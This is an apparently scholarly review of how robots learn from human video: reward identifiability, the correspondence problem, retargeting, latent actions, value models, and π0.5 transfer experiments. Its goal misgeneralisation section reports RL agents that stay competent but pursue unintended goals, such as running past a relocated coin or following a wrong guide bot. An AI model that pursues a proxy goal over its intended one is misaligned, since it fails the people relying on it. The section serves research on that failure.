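Watching the person in a different environment can provide more evidence of their goal. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) first set aside the ambiguity that arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, never changes what anyone does. They illustrate the remaining ambiguity with a maze. An agent that takes the shortest path to a square *x* and passes through a square *y* on the way may value only *x*, or it may value *y* as well. Moving the walls so that *y* is close and *x* is far away shows which is true.

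An experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can provably recover any reward that isn't constant, to any accuracy. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, then works out the value of every other state by offering gambles between the best and the worst. Nobody can run this procedure on a person in a kitchen, and a single environment can leave much of the reward undetermined even in a toy problem. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, the best single-maze method tested still misjudged the value of some square by more than 5.

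Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a more lifelike demonstrator, who chooses better actions more often but not always. They showed that a policy π is optimal for every reward of the form

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)]

where λ measures how noisy the demonstrator is, E[*v*(*s*′)] is the average of *v* over the states that the action may lead to, and *v* can be any function of the state. The function *v* turns out to be the person's expected total from each state onwards. Behaviour reveals how good an action is overall, but not how much of that is immediate and how much lies in what it makes possible later. Someone may put a mug by the lamp because it belongs there, or because they are about to sit down there.

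If *v* is zero everywhere, the reward becomes λ log π(*a* | *s*), which rewards the person for doing exactly what they did. Summed over a recording, this reward is the behaviour-cloning objective multiplied by a constant. So if the observer has watched the person in only one environment, "they wanted to make those movements" is always one of the valid explanations.

Observing behaviour in two environments is typically enough to remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies driven by the same reward determine that reward up to a constant, provided the settings differ sufficiently in what actions lead to or in how much the future counts. Putting a lid on the mug is such a change, because it alters what happens when the mug tips but not how much the person would mind a wet laptop. If the person then moves the lidded mug straight over the laptop, the earlier detour was meant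 to avoid a spill.

The theorem, though, requires the observer to know how randomly the person acts, how far ahead they look and what every action leads to. If the two settings are too alike, small errors in estimating the behaviour become large errors in the inferred reward. Above all, the observer must know what the person would do in every state, but a film shows only one path through a few of them.

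### Which second film would help?

Suppose the mug in the original film came to rest 20 centimetres from the front edge of a table 80 centimetres deep. The person may have been repeating a practised sweep of the arm, aiming for that exact spot, or keeping the mug back from the edge. All three explanations fit the film. The table below shows where the mug would end up in another film under each explanation.

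| What changes in the next film | Repeating the arc | Aiming for the spot | Keeping back from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Old spot | Old spot | Old spot, or another as far from the edge |
| Mug starts 30 cm further along | 30 cm past the old spot | Old spot | Any place well back from the edge |
| Table is 18 cm narrower at the front | Old spot, now 2 cm from the edge | Old spot, now 2 cm from the edge | About 20 cm from the new edge |
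| Both | 30 cm past the old spot, 2 cm from the edge | Old spot, 2 cm from the edge | About 20 cm from the new edge |

A single film with both changes distinguishes all three explanations. If the person sets the mug down 20 centimetres from the new edge, that rules out the arc and the spot. Other explanations remain, however. The person may like a mug to be a quarter of the way across the table. On the narrower table that would put it 15.5 centimetres from the edge instead of 20, and people don't place mugs precisely enough for that difference to settle the matter. A much deeper table would settle it, but only for an observer who had thought of this possibility.

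Engineers often choose in advance which features a robot can consider. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot that learned from demonstrations to hold a cup upright without moving it above electronics, a task close to the mug problem. Its roughly 95 features included distances to objects and whether an object was electronic, so the robot only had to learn that being electronic mattered. A policy trained on raw video isn't given these features, which makes it harder to infer what the person was avoiding.

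### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

The discussion so far has assumed that demonstrators are good at getting what they want, apart from some random noise. Real people forget things, misjudge distances and have habits that don't serve them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who doesn't know how rational the person is. They modelled the person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. Given a suitable planner, any reward fits any behaviour.

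The obvious response is to prefer the simplest combination. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the combination, and found that some absurd ones come out close to the shortest possible:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact did and 0 for anything else
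- a planner that always picks the smallest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed

They argue that any combination of reward and planner that explains the behaviour also contains it, since running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into one of the absurd combinations, so these can't be much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing the signs of a sensible reward and its planner takes equally little code. The result describes a person who wants to pour coffee into the laptop and reliably fails. This person would act exactly as a careful one does in every room, so filming in more rooms doesn't help.

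The practical importance of this result is debatable. The proof relies on a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than absurd ones, and they support this by pointing out how intricate human biases are. Nor does anyone judge other people by program length alone. The result does establish that an observer has to start with some assumptions about how people pursue what they want. People evidently share such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

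Gergely's teleological stance, in which infants expect people to reach their goals efficiently, is an assumption of this kind. It works well for inferring a person's goal when their hand keeps slipping off a dumbbell, but less well for precautions, which look like wasted effort on film.

### The same action in a different body

Even a robot that only wants to copy movements faces a choice that the film can't make for it. The *a*ₜ in the cloning objective must be something the robot can do, and a video of a human hand contains no robot actions. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, set out the difficulty in general terms. An imitator needs a mapping between the demonstrator's states and its own, and between their actions, such that corresponding actions from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. There are usually many such mappings. The imitator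 then looks for the behaviour that minimises

Σ *d*((*y*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ), (*x*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ))

where *y*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are the demonstrator's state and actions at step *i*, *x*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the imitator's, and *d* measures how different they are.

What the robot copies depends on *d*, the measure of how far its behaviour differs from the demonstration. If *d* leaves out states, the robot copies only movements. If it leaves out actions, the robot is an emulator, free to reach the same states by other movements. If it compares only the last step, only the end result matters. An engineer decides which of these the robot will do by writing down *d*, whereas psychologists have to find out by experiment which a chimpanzee is doing.

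Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's clearest illustration uses chess pieces. A queen makes a zigzag of three moves, and a knight or a bishop has to imitate it within the rules for its own piece. A bishop can follow the general shape of the zigzag quite well. But if the queen finishes on a square of the other colour, the bishop can never reach it, so whether the bishop imitates well depends on whether one compares the path or the destination. *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, applies the idea to physical machines. It describes a system that turns one human demonstration into actions for differently built robots, using different measures of how well the actions match the demonstration.

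Suppose a person moves a mug of coffee around a laptop to keep the keyboard safe from spills, and a robot with an arm half as long copies the movement. If the robot copies the person's joint angles, the mug makes a smaller sweep, which may well cross the laptop, and stops about halfway. If it copies the hand's path through space, the mug clears the laptop, although the robot's elbow might not. If it copies only the mug's final position, it loses the detour. None of these measures includes the distance between the coffee and the keyboard. An engineer could add it, but only after noticing that the person was protecting the laptop.

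People can avoid the problem by demonstrating on the robot itself. In *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020) note two ways to do this, teleoperation and kinesthetic teaching, in which a person moves the robot's arm by hand. Neither is possible with human video, so every method that uses it contains some choice of *d*, even if that choice is never stated.

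### Competence without the intended goal

Training a robot with the right reward instead of demonstrations doesn't guarantee that it learns the right goal either, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end.

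Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong outcome. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score in every training level, just as the arc and the spot fit the same film. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, though, agents trained to find cheese near one corner kept using the corner as a cue unless the cheese could appear across quite a large area in training.

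The case closest to learning from people is in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An agent was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own rewards.

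*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes the same agent and adds that it kept repeating the wrong route after the bot had left. The agent's developers couldn't tell whether it had memorised a path through space or the order of the spheres. They suggested moving the spheres when the bot leaves, which is the same remedy as moving the mug and the table edge.

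Varying the training levels at random is the standard precaution against such errors, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained this way in simple grid worlds could still learn the wrong goal. Methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though they could also fail. Such methods make sense if a wrong goal lowers the score slightly in most levels and greatly in a few.

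Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a particular object in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then gave the agents pairs of objects to choose between, many of which the agents had never seen. A single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so neither feature always matters more.

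Brown and Young also found that preferences learned in the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. A robot that trains on human video and then practises on its own also learns in stages, but Brown and Young studied small networks in mazes eight squares wide and used rewards in both stages.

Cloned robot policies can make a similar mistake without any reward. One cause is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that merely accompanied the demonstrator's action. In another of Emukpere and colleagues' experiments, each of the five objects appeared in three of the table's five regions during training, and then in the other two during testing. SmolVLA had seen every object and every region, but not in those combinations, and its success rate fell from 44% to zero. The gripper ended up within five centimetres of the named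 object in every trial with familiar combinations, but in only 2% of trials with new ones. It still grasped something in 31% of the new trials, compared with 57% of the familiar ones. The policy had kept some of its grasping skill, but what looked like a goal of fetching the named object was probably little more than a habit of reaching for the places where that object had been during training.

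## What does each way of using human video pass on to a robot?

Emukpere and colleagues trained their policies to match recorded actions. Engineers can also train a network to predict where the mug will go next, how close the job is to being finished, or what a different person would do in another kitchen. Each of these choices implies a version of Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *d*, the measure of how far a robot's behaviour differs from a demonstration, though researchers rarely write it down. One way to find it is to ask whether the training would penalise a robot for getting the mug to the right place by an unusual movement.

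### Hands as robot actions

The most direct method treats a human hand as another robot hand. In *EgoMimic* (2024), people wore camera glasses while they worked, and software tracked their hands in three dimensions. A single policy then learned from the human and robot recordings together, which is called co-training. According to *MimicDreamer* (2025), EgoVLA first learns to predict wrist and hand motion from human video alone. Software converts its predictions into robot joint angles, and further training on robot data refines the policy.

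Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, describe the recipe behind the 20,854 hours of video mentioned earlier. Software estimates how the head-mounted camera moved and where 21 points on the hand were in each frame. It then expresses the wrist's position and orientation, *W*ₜ, relative to the start of a short stretch of movement:

Δ*W*ₜ = *W*₀⁻¹*W*ₜ

This removes the effect of the person's head movements. For the fingers, an optimisation procedure finds the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best fit the human pose. Converting human motion into motion that a particular robot can perform is called retargeting. The network then receives an image and an instruction and has to predict the next wrist motion and finger angles.

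The mug and the laptop are in the image, so they can influence the prediction, but the network doesn't have to predict anything about them. An unusual arm movement counts as an error even if it would also deliver the mug, while an otherwise correct movement in which the fingers close a centimetre above the handle counts as only a very small error.

Zheng and colleagues found that the error on unseen human video fell steadily as they added training video, following

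*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

where *L* is the mean squared error in predicting wrist and hand motion. The paper gives *D* in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so *D* is presumably in thousands of hours. Either way, each doubling of the video lowers the error by about 0.002. Models with a lower error also completed more of their tasks on a real robot. To predict a hand well, a model may need to recognise what the person is doing, but the formula measures only how well it predicts movement.

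The details of the movement evidently matter. When the researchers pretrained the robot on wrist motion alone, without finger motion, it did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. If the robot had mainly learned from the video what people were trying to achieve, leaving out finger motion should have done less harm.

GR00T N1.7 uses the same approach. According to NVIDIA, one component of the model breaks a task into steps and a second produces the motor commands. NVIDIA also says the model's pretraining combined about 32,000 hours of human video and real demonstrations with about 8,000 hours of simulated data, so not everything the model does can be attributed to human video.

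### Motion rebuilt in simulation

A robot that copies a human movement exactly may still drop a mug, because its fingers differ from human fingers in length and grip. Some methods therefore use a physics simulator to find commands that reproduce the motion despite these differences.

*Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary single-camera video. Vision models reconstruct the hand and the shape of the object it is holding, and track both from frame to frame. A search procedure then tries many sequences of robot commands in simulation and gradually concentrates on those that keep the hand and object closest to the reconstruction. The reconstructions are noisy, so the search begins by holding the object still while the robot hand settles its grip. The search also nudges the object at random to rule out precarious grips.

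The researchers count a result as a success if the object stays, on average, within 10 centimetres and about 29 degrees of its reconstructed path. This tolerance may be good enough for a whisk, but a full mug would spill at a tilt of 25 degrees. The simulation also contains only the hand and one object, which is a bigger problem for precautions. If the person carried the mug round a laptop, the simulated mug follows the same curve with no laptop there. Paliwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that people also express their intentions through how their hands relate to the rest of the scene.

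Reinforcement learning can replace the search. *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos* (2026) trains a separate policy for each motion on each humanoid robot. The reward depends on matching the motion's joint angles, body position, and hand and foot positions, and has no term for any object. The policy can recover from disturbances, so it has a goal by the behavioural definition, but that goal is the movement itself.

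Wu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generated Video Plans in Simulation Towards Versatile Dexterous Controllers*, reward the robot for both hand and object motion, although their reference motions come from AI-generated videos and not from filmed people. The largest object term is

5 exp(−80*e*)

where *e* is the distance in metres between the object and where the reference has it at that moment. An object exactly on course earns 5, an object 2 centimetres off earns about 1, and an object 5 centimetres off earns less than 0.1. A robot that takes the mug to the right place by a different route therefore earns almost nothing from this term on the way.

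Once the hand touches the object, finger positions count for less. If the object is lifted in the reference motion but the robot doesn't lift it, the reward for matching the hand drops to zero, so the robot can't earn it by copying the movement with an empty gripper. Because the reward depends on both the movement and its result, this is imitation in the full sense that psychologists use.

Human finger positions are of little use to a robot with a two-finger gripper. In *Imitating What Works*, Zhai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) discard them and keep only the object's path, meaning its position and orientation over time. They pair each path with several possible grasps and try the combinations on a simulated robot. If no grasp works, they throw the path away. Otherwise, they use the results to train the policy to choose grasps that suit the task. This is closer to emulation, since the robot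 doesn't have to copy the person's grasp, but the object still has to follow the path along which the person moved it.

However, the discarded grasp can matter to other people. A person who offers a knife handle-first has to hold it by the blade. A robot that copied only the knife's path could point the handle towards the other person while gripping the handle, leaving them only the blade to take.

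### Codes shared by people and robots

Engineers can also let a network learn what information to keep. In *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an encoder receives two moments from a recording and summarises the change between them in 32 numbers, called a latent action. A decoder must then reconstruct the second moment from the first moment and the latent action. The same encoder handles human video and robot recordings. A policy then learns to predict latent actions together with robot commands, and it learns from the robot recordings which commands go with which latent actions.

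This objective doesn't distinguish the hand's movement from the mug's. The 32 numbers retain whatever helps most with the reconstruction, which probably favours large, visible changes. A few centimetres between a mug and the edge of a table barely change the picture, so the code may lose that distance even if the person placed the mug carefully.

*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of recordings instead. Its method, WATCH, gives the model a recording of one person doing a task and a single frame of another person about to do the same task somewhere else. The model has to predict the second person's movements and the rest of the second video. Memorising the first person's surroundings doesn't help, so the model has to rely on what the two performances have in common.

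In principle, this should favour common habits over individual quirks. A precaution that most people take helps the model predict what someone else will do, but one person's tap of a spoon on the mug doesn't. However, the researchers choose pairs that are similar in motion as well as in task. Two people who reach the same result in different ways will seldom form a pair, so the model gets little practice in recognising a shared goal when the movements differ.

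Park and colleagues tested what the model takes from the first recording by replacing it. A recording of similar motion from a different source raised the prediction error from 0.0322 to 0.0335, which was not a statistically significant increase. A recording of a different task raised it to 0.0367, which was significant. They conclude that the model is tracking the task. But a different task usually involves different movements, so the model may be tracking the movements instead. Testing a recording of the same task done with different movements would distinguish the two explanations.

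*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot follow a single human video of a task it has never trained on. The system estimates how far the robot has got through the procedure in the video, predicts what the robot's cameras should see at the next stage, and works out actions that would produce that view. The robot can move differently from the person, but it has learned to go through the same stages. Those stages could include a pointless tap with a spoon, so HOST would be a good candidate for the needless-step test.

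### Video turned into words

A vision-language model can turn a recording into a written description for a robot to work from. The sentence "carry the mug to the far end of the table" gives the outcome but none of the person's movements. If the person took a detour, that information reaches the robot only if the description includes it.

A description in words could also include a reason, such as "goes round the laptop in case of spills", which hand positions and object paths cannot. But the model would supply that reason itself, so the robot's caution would come as much from the model's general knowledge as from the person on film.

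Written descriptions often accompany movement data instead of replacing it. *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a video of a person into a video of a robot doing the same task. The system uses one code for the task and another for the body, and its training penalises any information the two codes share. The task code still combines a written goal with the object's path and the motion of the person's hand, so part of what the researchers call the task is how the person moved.

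### Judging progress

Human video can also teach a model to judge how well a task is going, and a robot can use those judgments to correct its own mistakes. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the self-improvement system described earlier raised the success rate from 40% to 81%.

They began by training three models on about a million samples of human video. The policy proposes movements of the wrist, plus one number for how far the hand is closed. The dynamics model takes the current scene and a proposed movement, and predicts the scene 30 steps later. The value model estimates how close a scene is to success. For a moment *t* in a recording that ends at *T*, its training target is

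*V*ₜ = γ^(*T*−*t*) *r*

where *r* is 1 if the recording ends in success and −1 if it ends in failure, and γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.99, a scene 100 steps before a successful end would be worth 0.37, and a scene 50 steps before it would be worth 0.61.

The robot then spent three hours trying simple actions, such as closing a drawer, so that the dynamics and value models could adjust to its body and its mistakes. For each task, the policy also learned from 25 teleoperated demonstrations. Two practice rounds of 20 attempts each followed. People reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, but never showed the robot what it should have done.

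A failed attempt doesn't show which action would have worked, so for each moment in a failure, the system searches for a moment from a successful attempt that looks similar and has a similar value. It uses that moment to guide the policy as it proposes new actions, predicts the result of each, and selects the one whose predicted result has the highest value. The policy then trains on these corrections along with the successful attempts.

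To find out whether this way of choosing mattered, the researchers kept the practice data the same and changed only the corrections. They tested each version 75 times across five of the tasks.

| Correction for a failed moment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 62.7% |
| The action from the similar successful moment | 58.7% |
| A proposal chosen at random | 52.0% |
| The proposal chosen by a vision-language model | 64.0% |
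| The proposal with the highest predicted value | 85.3% |

Copying what had worked in a similar situation was no better than making no correction (the difference was three trials out of 75). Choosing a correction by its predicted outcome was much better. In a separate test, the researchers put the robot back into 30 failed situations. The highest-valued proposal led to a recovery in 19 of them, and the lowest-valued proposal in one.

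This method leans towards emulation, because an unusual movement that delivers the mug counts as a success. It also rewards the robot for skipping the detour round the laptop. The value model scores a scene higher the closer it is to the end, so 30 steps spent going straight over the laptop would usually gain more than 30 steps spent going round it. Even if everyone in the videos went round, the model learned from them only how far each scene was from the end.

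The robot might still take the long route because its proposals come from a policy that learned from demonstrations. Also, if careful people never hold a mug above a laptop, the value model has no examples of that scene and may not rate it highly.

The value model does not reliably recognise lasting damage either. In eight of the 37 failed attempts the researchers examined, an error changed the scene so that the robot could no longer complete the task. Of the frames after those errors, 18% still passed every check and went into training with a supposed correction. These corrections made up about 7% of all those used in training.

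It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from judging outcomes in human video. When Chen and colleagues pretrained all three models on robot data instead, the robot succeeded in 61.3% of trials. Switching the dynamics and value models to human video raised this to 69.3%, and switching the policy as well raised it to 85.3%. The first gain is six trials out of 75, which could be chance. The larger gain came from the policy, which proposes movements, so even in this system much of what the robot learned from human video may have been movement.

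### What do researchers mean by "intent"?

*LUCID* (Gupta, Shi and Yuan, 2026) trains an intent model on human video, much of it from YouTube, and a separate controller in simulation. It defines intent as a prediction of how the object will move over the next second, along with a rough pose for the palm. The intent model learns by minimising the squared error between the predicted and actual positions of the palm and of points on the object. This is close to behaviour cloning, except that the model mainly predicts the object's movement rather than the arm's.

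The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, mainly with a reward for keeping the object on its predicted path. It can depart from the suggested palm pose when the robot's body requires it. The same intent model works with either a robot hand or a two-finger gripper.

When the person starts to carry the mug round the laptop, the intent in this sense is the mug's movement to the left over the next second. It would be the same if the person were going left to fetch the sugar. The model keeps making new predictions from the current view, so it could respond if someone moved the laptop, but only if it had learned from its training videos that laptops affect where mugs go.

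In one LUCID demonstration, the robot did something close to following a custom. After wiping a surface, it put the used tissue in a bin, although the researchers hadn't explicitly trained the model to bin it for this task. People often throw a tissue away after wiping something up, and a model that predicts where the tissue goes next could learn this pattern. But this is a single example, and the robot could do this without treating a tissue left on the table as a mistake.

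Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-World Model*, go further towards emulation. In their model, two actions are equivalent if they do the same thing to the objects. If *s* describes the arrangement of the objects and *u* is an action, the predicted effect is

δ(*s*, *u*) = *Q*(*D*(*s*, *u*)) − *Q*(*s*)

where *D* predicts the next arrangement and *Q* extracts the relations between the objects. A human action and a robot action are interchangeable in a given situation if their effects are nearly equal, however different the movements look. A model could satisfy this condition by ignoring actions altogether and always predicting the same effect, so another training term penalises it for failing to distinguish actions whose effects differ.

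The model represents relations between objects, so it could in principle include the distance from the mug to the laptop, which a hand pose or a single object's path leaves out. But the system would have to track the laptop, which plays no part in moving the mug. The robot also follows the demonstration's sequence of arrangements, so it can't take just any route to the final one.

### From movement to outcome

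The table lists the main methods roughly in order, from those that follow the person's movement most closely to those most focused on the outcome. It also shows the robot data each one needs.

| Method | What training compares | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos* | Joint and body motion | Simulation, repeated for each motion and robot |
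| Zheng and colleagues (EgoScale) | Wrist and finger motion | 4 hours matched to human recordings, then usually 100 demonstrations per task |
| Paliwal and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Hand and object motion | Simulation |
| Park and colleagues (WATCH) | A second person's movements and video | Robot demonstrations in a final training stage |
| Liu and colleagues (WLA³) | The visible change between two moments | Robot recordings alongside human video |
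| *HOST* | The next stage of the procedure, as the robot would see it | 193,462 robot recordings beforehand, none for a new task |
| Zhai and colleagues | The object's path after the grasp | Simulation |
| Gupta and colleagues (LUCID) | The object's path over the next second, plus a rough palm pose | Simulation, repeated for each type of robot |
| *Co-World Model* | Effects on the relations between objects | Robot recordings paired with human ones, none for a new task |
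| Chen and colleagues (self-improvement) | Predicted closeness to success | About 400 autonomous trials, then 25 demonstrations and 40 attempts per task |

Tracked hands and retargeted motion lean towards imitation because their *d* compares the robot's body movements with the person's, moment by moment. Object-based intent and learned values lean towards emulation because the comparison leaves out most or all of the body. This order is a guide to what training rewards, but a robot may behave differently. Matching movements across enough different scenes can produce something that looks like a goal, as with the person who always moves the mug towards the same spot.

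Methods that need no robot demonstrations use simulation instead, and the simulator contains only what someone has put into it. Methods that use robot demonstrations sometimes need very few. Zheng and colleagues taught a robot to fold a shirt with one robot demonstration, but they supplemented it with 100 human demonstrations that they had recorded to match the robot's set-up.

Robot demonstrations also make it harder to tell where a precaution came from, because a person was steering the robot. If a robot trained on thousands of hours of human video and 100 teleoperated demonstrations keeps a mug away from a laptop, it may have learned this from a careful operator rather than from the video.

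### What nobody labels

None of these methods gives the model a person's reason for taking a step. The training data include hand poses, object positions, later frames, the name of the task and whether it succeeded. A written description could include a reason, but the descriptions in these systems contain the task's name or its goal.

The data also don't identify what a person avoided doing. If someone carries a mug around a laptop, the recording has no frame with the mug above the laptop. If there was no cushion in the scene, it also has no frame with the mug above a cushion. A model can learn that both are rare, but it can't learn from the recording that the first is dangerous and the second just never came up.

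Examples of human restraint may be missing from the training data. When Paliwal and colleagues sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection that others had already filtered for hands touching objects, they found meaningful interaction in only 187, and only 83 were good enough to use. Most of the rest were no doubt useless for teaching a robot to handle things, but the same filter would also remove clips of a person waiting for a pan to cool or keeping their hands away from a saw, because that person isn't handling anything.

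When a recording does include restraint, what a robot learns from it depends on the training signal. Suppose the person carrying the coffee stops for two seconds to let a child run past. For those seconds, EgoScale is trained to predict a hand that barely moves, and LUCID a mug that stays where it is. Either model could learn to stop for children if enough recordings showed people doing so. The self-improvement system's value model will usually score a proposal to keep going higher than a proposal to wait, because waiting brings the mug no closer to success.

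## Does human video teach a robot new tasks or only new motions?

A training signal limits what a robot can learn from human video, but finding out what it did learn takes an experiment. One way is to leave something out of the robot's own data, show it only in human recordings, and test whether the robot can do it. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues ran four such tests on π0.5, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They presented the study at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

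### Four things that only people had shown

People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while they repeated four tasks, three of them for three hours each and the fourth for five. Software turned the pose of each hand into an action for a robot arm. It did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the robot could learn when to close its gripper only from robot data. The researchers also labelled each short step in words, such as "pick up the spice bottle".

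π0.5 has a high-level policy that takes the overall command and the camera images and produces the next step in words, and a low-level policy that turns that step into arm movements. Kareer and colleagues fine-tuned it on an even mix of human data and robot data from the most similar task, and compared the result with a version fine-tuned on the robot data alone.

| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
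|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | This particular kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | This particular bedroom, and where its necklace and hair clip go | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

For the spice rack and the dresser, the figures show how often the robot finished the whole job. For the table, they are scores for putting nine items in either the rubbish or a bin for dishes, and for the eggs, they are sorting accuracy. Each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials. The dresser result could be due to chance if each model had 20 trials, though that is less likely with 40. But all four results improved, and the gain for the spice rack is large.

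Egg sorting is the most informative of the four because the robot's own data covered picking up eggs and placing them in cartons, but not sorting them. In the test, the robot had two cartons and a bowl of six white and six brown eggs. It scored a point for each white egg it put in the left carton and each brown egg it put in the right one. Without human video, its accuracy was 57%, little better than the 50% it would get by placing eggs at random. Adding five hours of video of people sorting eggs raised its accuracy to 78%.

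The robot also placed four more eggs correctly on average. The rise in sorting accuracy from 57% to 78% explains only about 2.5 of these, even if all 12 eggs were packed. The robot must also have got more eggs into the cartons, so the human video apparently helped it both handle the eggs and follow the sorting rule.

Human video helped only after broad pretraining on robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models pretrained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the available combinations of scene and task, and with one also pretrained on data from many other kinds of robot. Human video did not help the models pretrained on none or a quarter of the combinations, and it may have hurt their performance on the dresser task. Clear gains appeared at three quarters, and they were largest when the pretraining included other robots.

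The effect was especially clear in egg sorting. Without human video, extra pretraining stopped helping the model after about 60% of the data, according to Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025). This makes sense, since no robot recording showed eggs sorted by colour. But the benefit of human video kept growing with more pretraining. Kareer and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the robot data, but the amount of data grew along with its diversity, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

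### Was it a task, a mapping or a label?

The egg result has at least three possible explanations. The robot may have learned the task, meaning it would work towards two sorted cartons even if someone moved them or put an egg in the wrong one. It may have learned only which place goes with which colour, so it moves white eggs left and brown ones right. Or the written labels may have supplied the goal, while the video mostly helped the robot carry it out.

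Kareer and colleagues ran egg sorting and table clearing without the high-level policy, so nothing produced a sentence for each egg, and the labels can't have guided the robot step by step. The improvement in both tasks must have come through the low-level policy.

However, the labels could have had an effect during training. The model learned to predict them from the same images it used to predict movements, which may have made egg colour more prominent in its internal representations. *SALA* (2026) shows that language can have this kind of influence. It trained a network to give similar internal codes to recordings with similar written descriptions. The share of the variation in those codes explained by the action rose from 0.41 to 0.67, while the share explained by the scene fell from 0.14 to 0.04. Measuring how much the labels contributed to egg sorting would require training π0.5 on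 the same human recordings without them.

The wording of the overall command also matters. "Sort the eggs" leaves the robot to work out which colour goes where, but "put the white eggs on the left" states the rule. The description of the egg task doesn't include the command's wording.

Kareer and colleagues tested the two levels separately on the spice rack and the dresser, which did use the high-level policy. They gave human data to the high-level policy only, the low-level policy only, both or neither. Giving it to both worked best, and the failures of the versions where only one policy got human data show why.

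When only the high-level policy had human data, the robot got suitable instructions but didn't always follow them. When told to put the necklace in the jewellery box, it sometimes used the organiser meant for the hair clip instead. When told to pick up the spice bottle, it picked up one that was already on the rack. In these cases, stating the goal correctly was not enough to produce the right action.

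When only the low-level policy was trained on human data, the high-level policy gave wrong instructions. It kept generating instructions to pick up a spice bottle long after the robot had picked one up, and often generated ones to put the hair clip on top of the dresser instead of in the organiser. In these two tasks, the labels and the recorded movements each captured a different part of what people were doing.

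Whether the robot learned a task or only a mapping from egg colour to hand movement is harder to decide, because every published result on the eggs fits a mapping. Behaviour cloning trains the model to predict that a hand holding a white egg will go left, and a model that does this well will sort the eggs. A robot with the goal of two sorted cartons should also take a brown egg out of the carton for white eggs, but the study doesn't report whether the robot ever corrected such a mistake. Unlike experiments with substituted objects, the test also didn't move or replace the cartons.

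A mapping from colour to place is still more than a motion, because the robot has to use a feature of the egg that didn't matter in its own data. It learned a new task in the everyday sense, but the evidence doesn't show that it learned a goal in the behavioural sense.

Another comparison makes it less likely that the model was inferring what people intended. For table clearing, Kareer and colleagues replaced the human recordings with about seven and a half hours of demonstrations from a different robot, a UR5 arm. These demonstrations also improved performance but, like the human recordings, helped less than data from the target robot. Meltzoff's toddlers, by contrast, learned much more from a person's failed attempts than from a mechanical device making similar movements. π0.5 seems to have learned from people much as it learned from another robot, although people were presumably steering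 the UR5.

### When the movement itself is new

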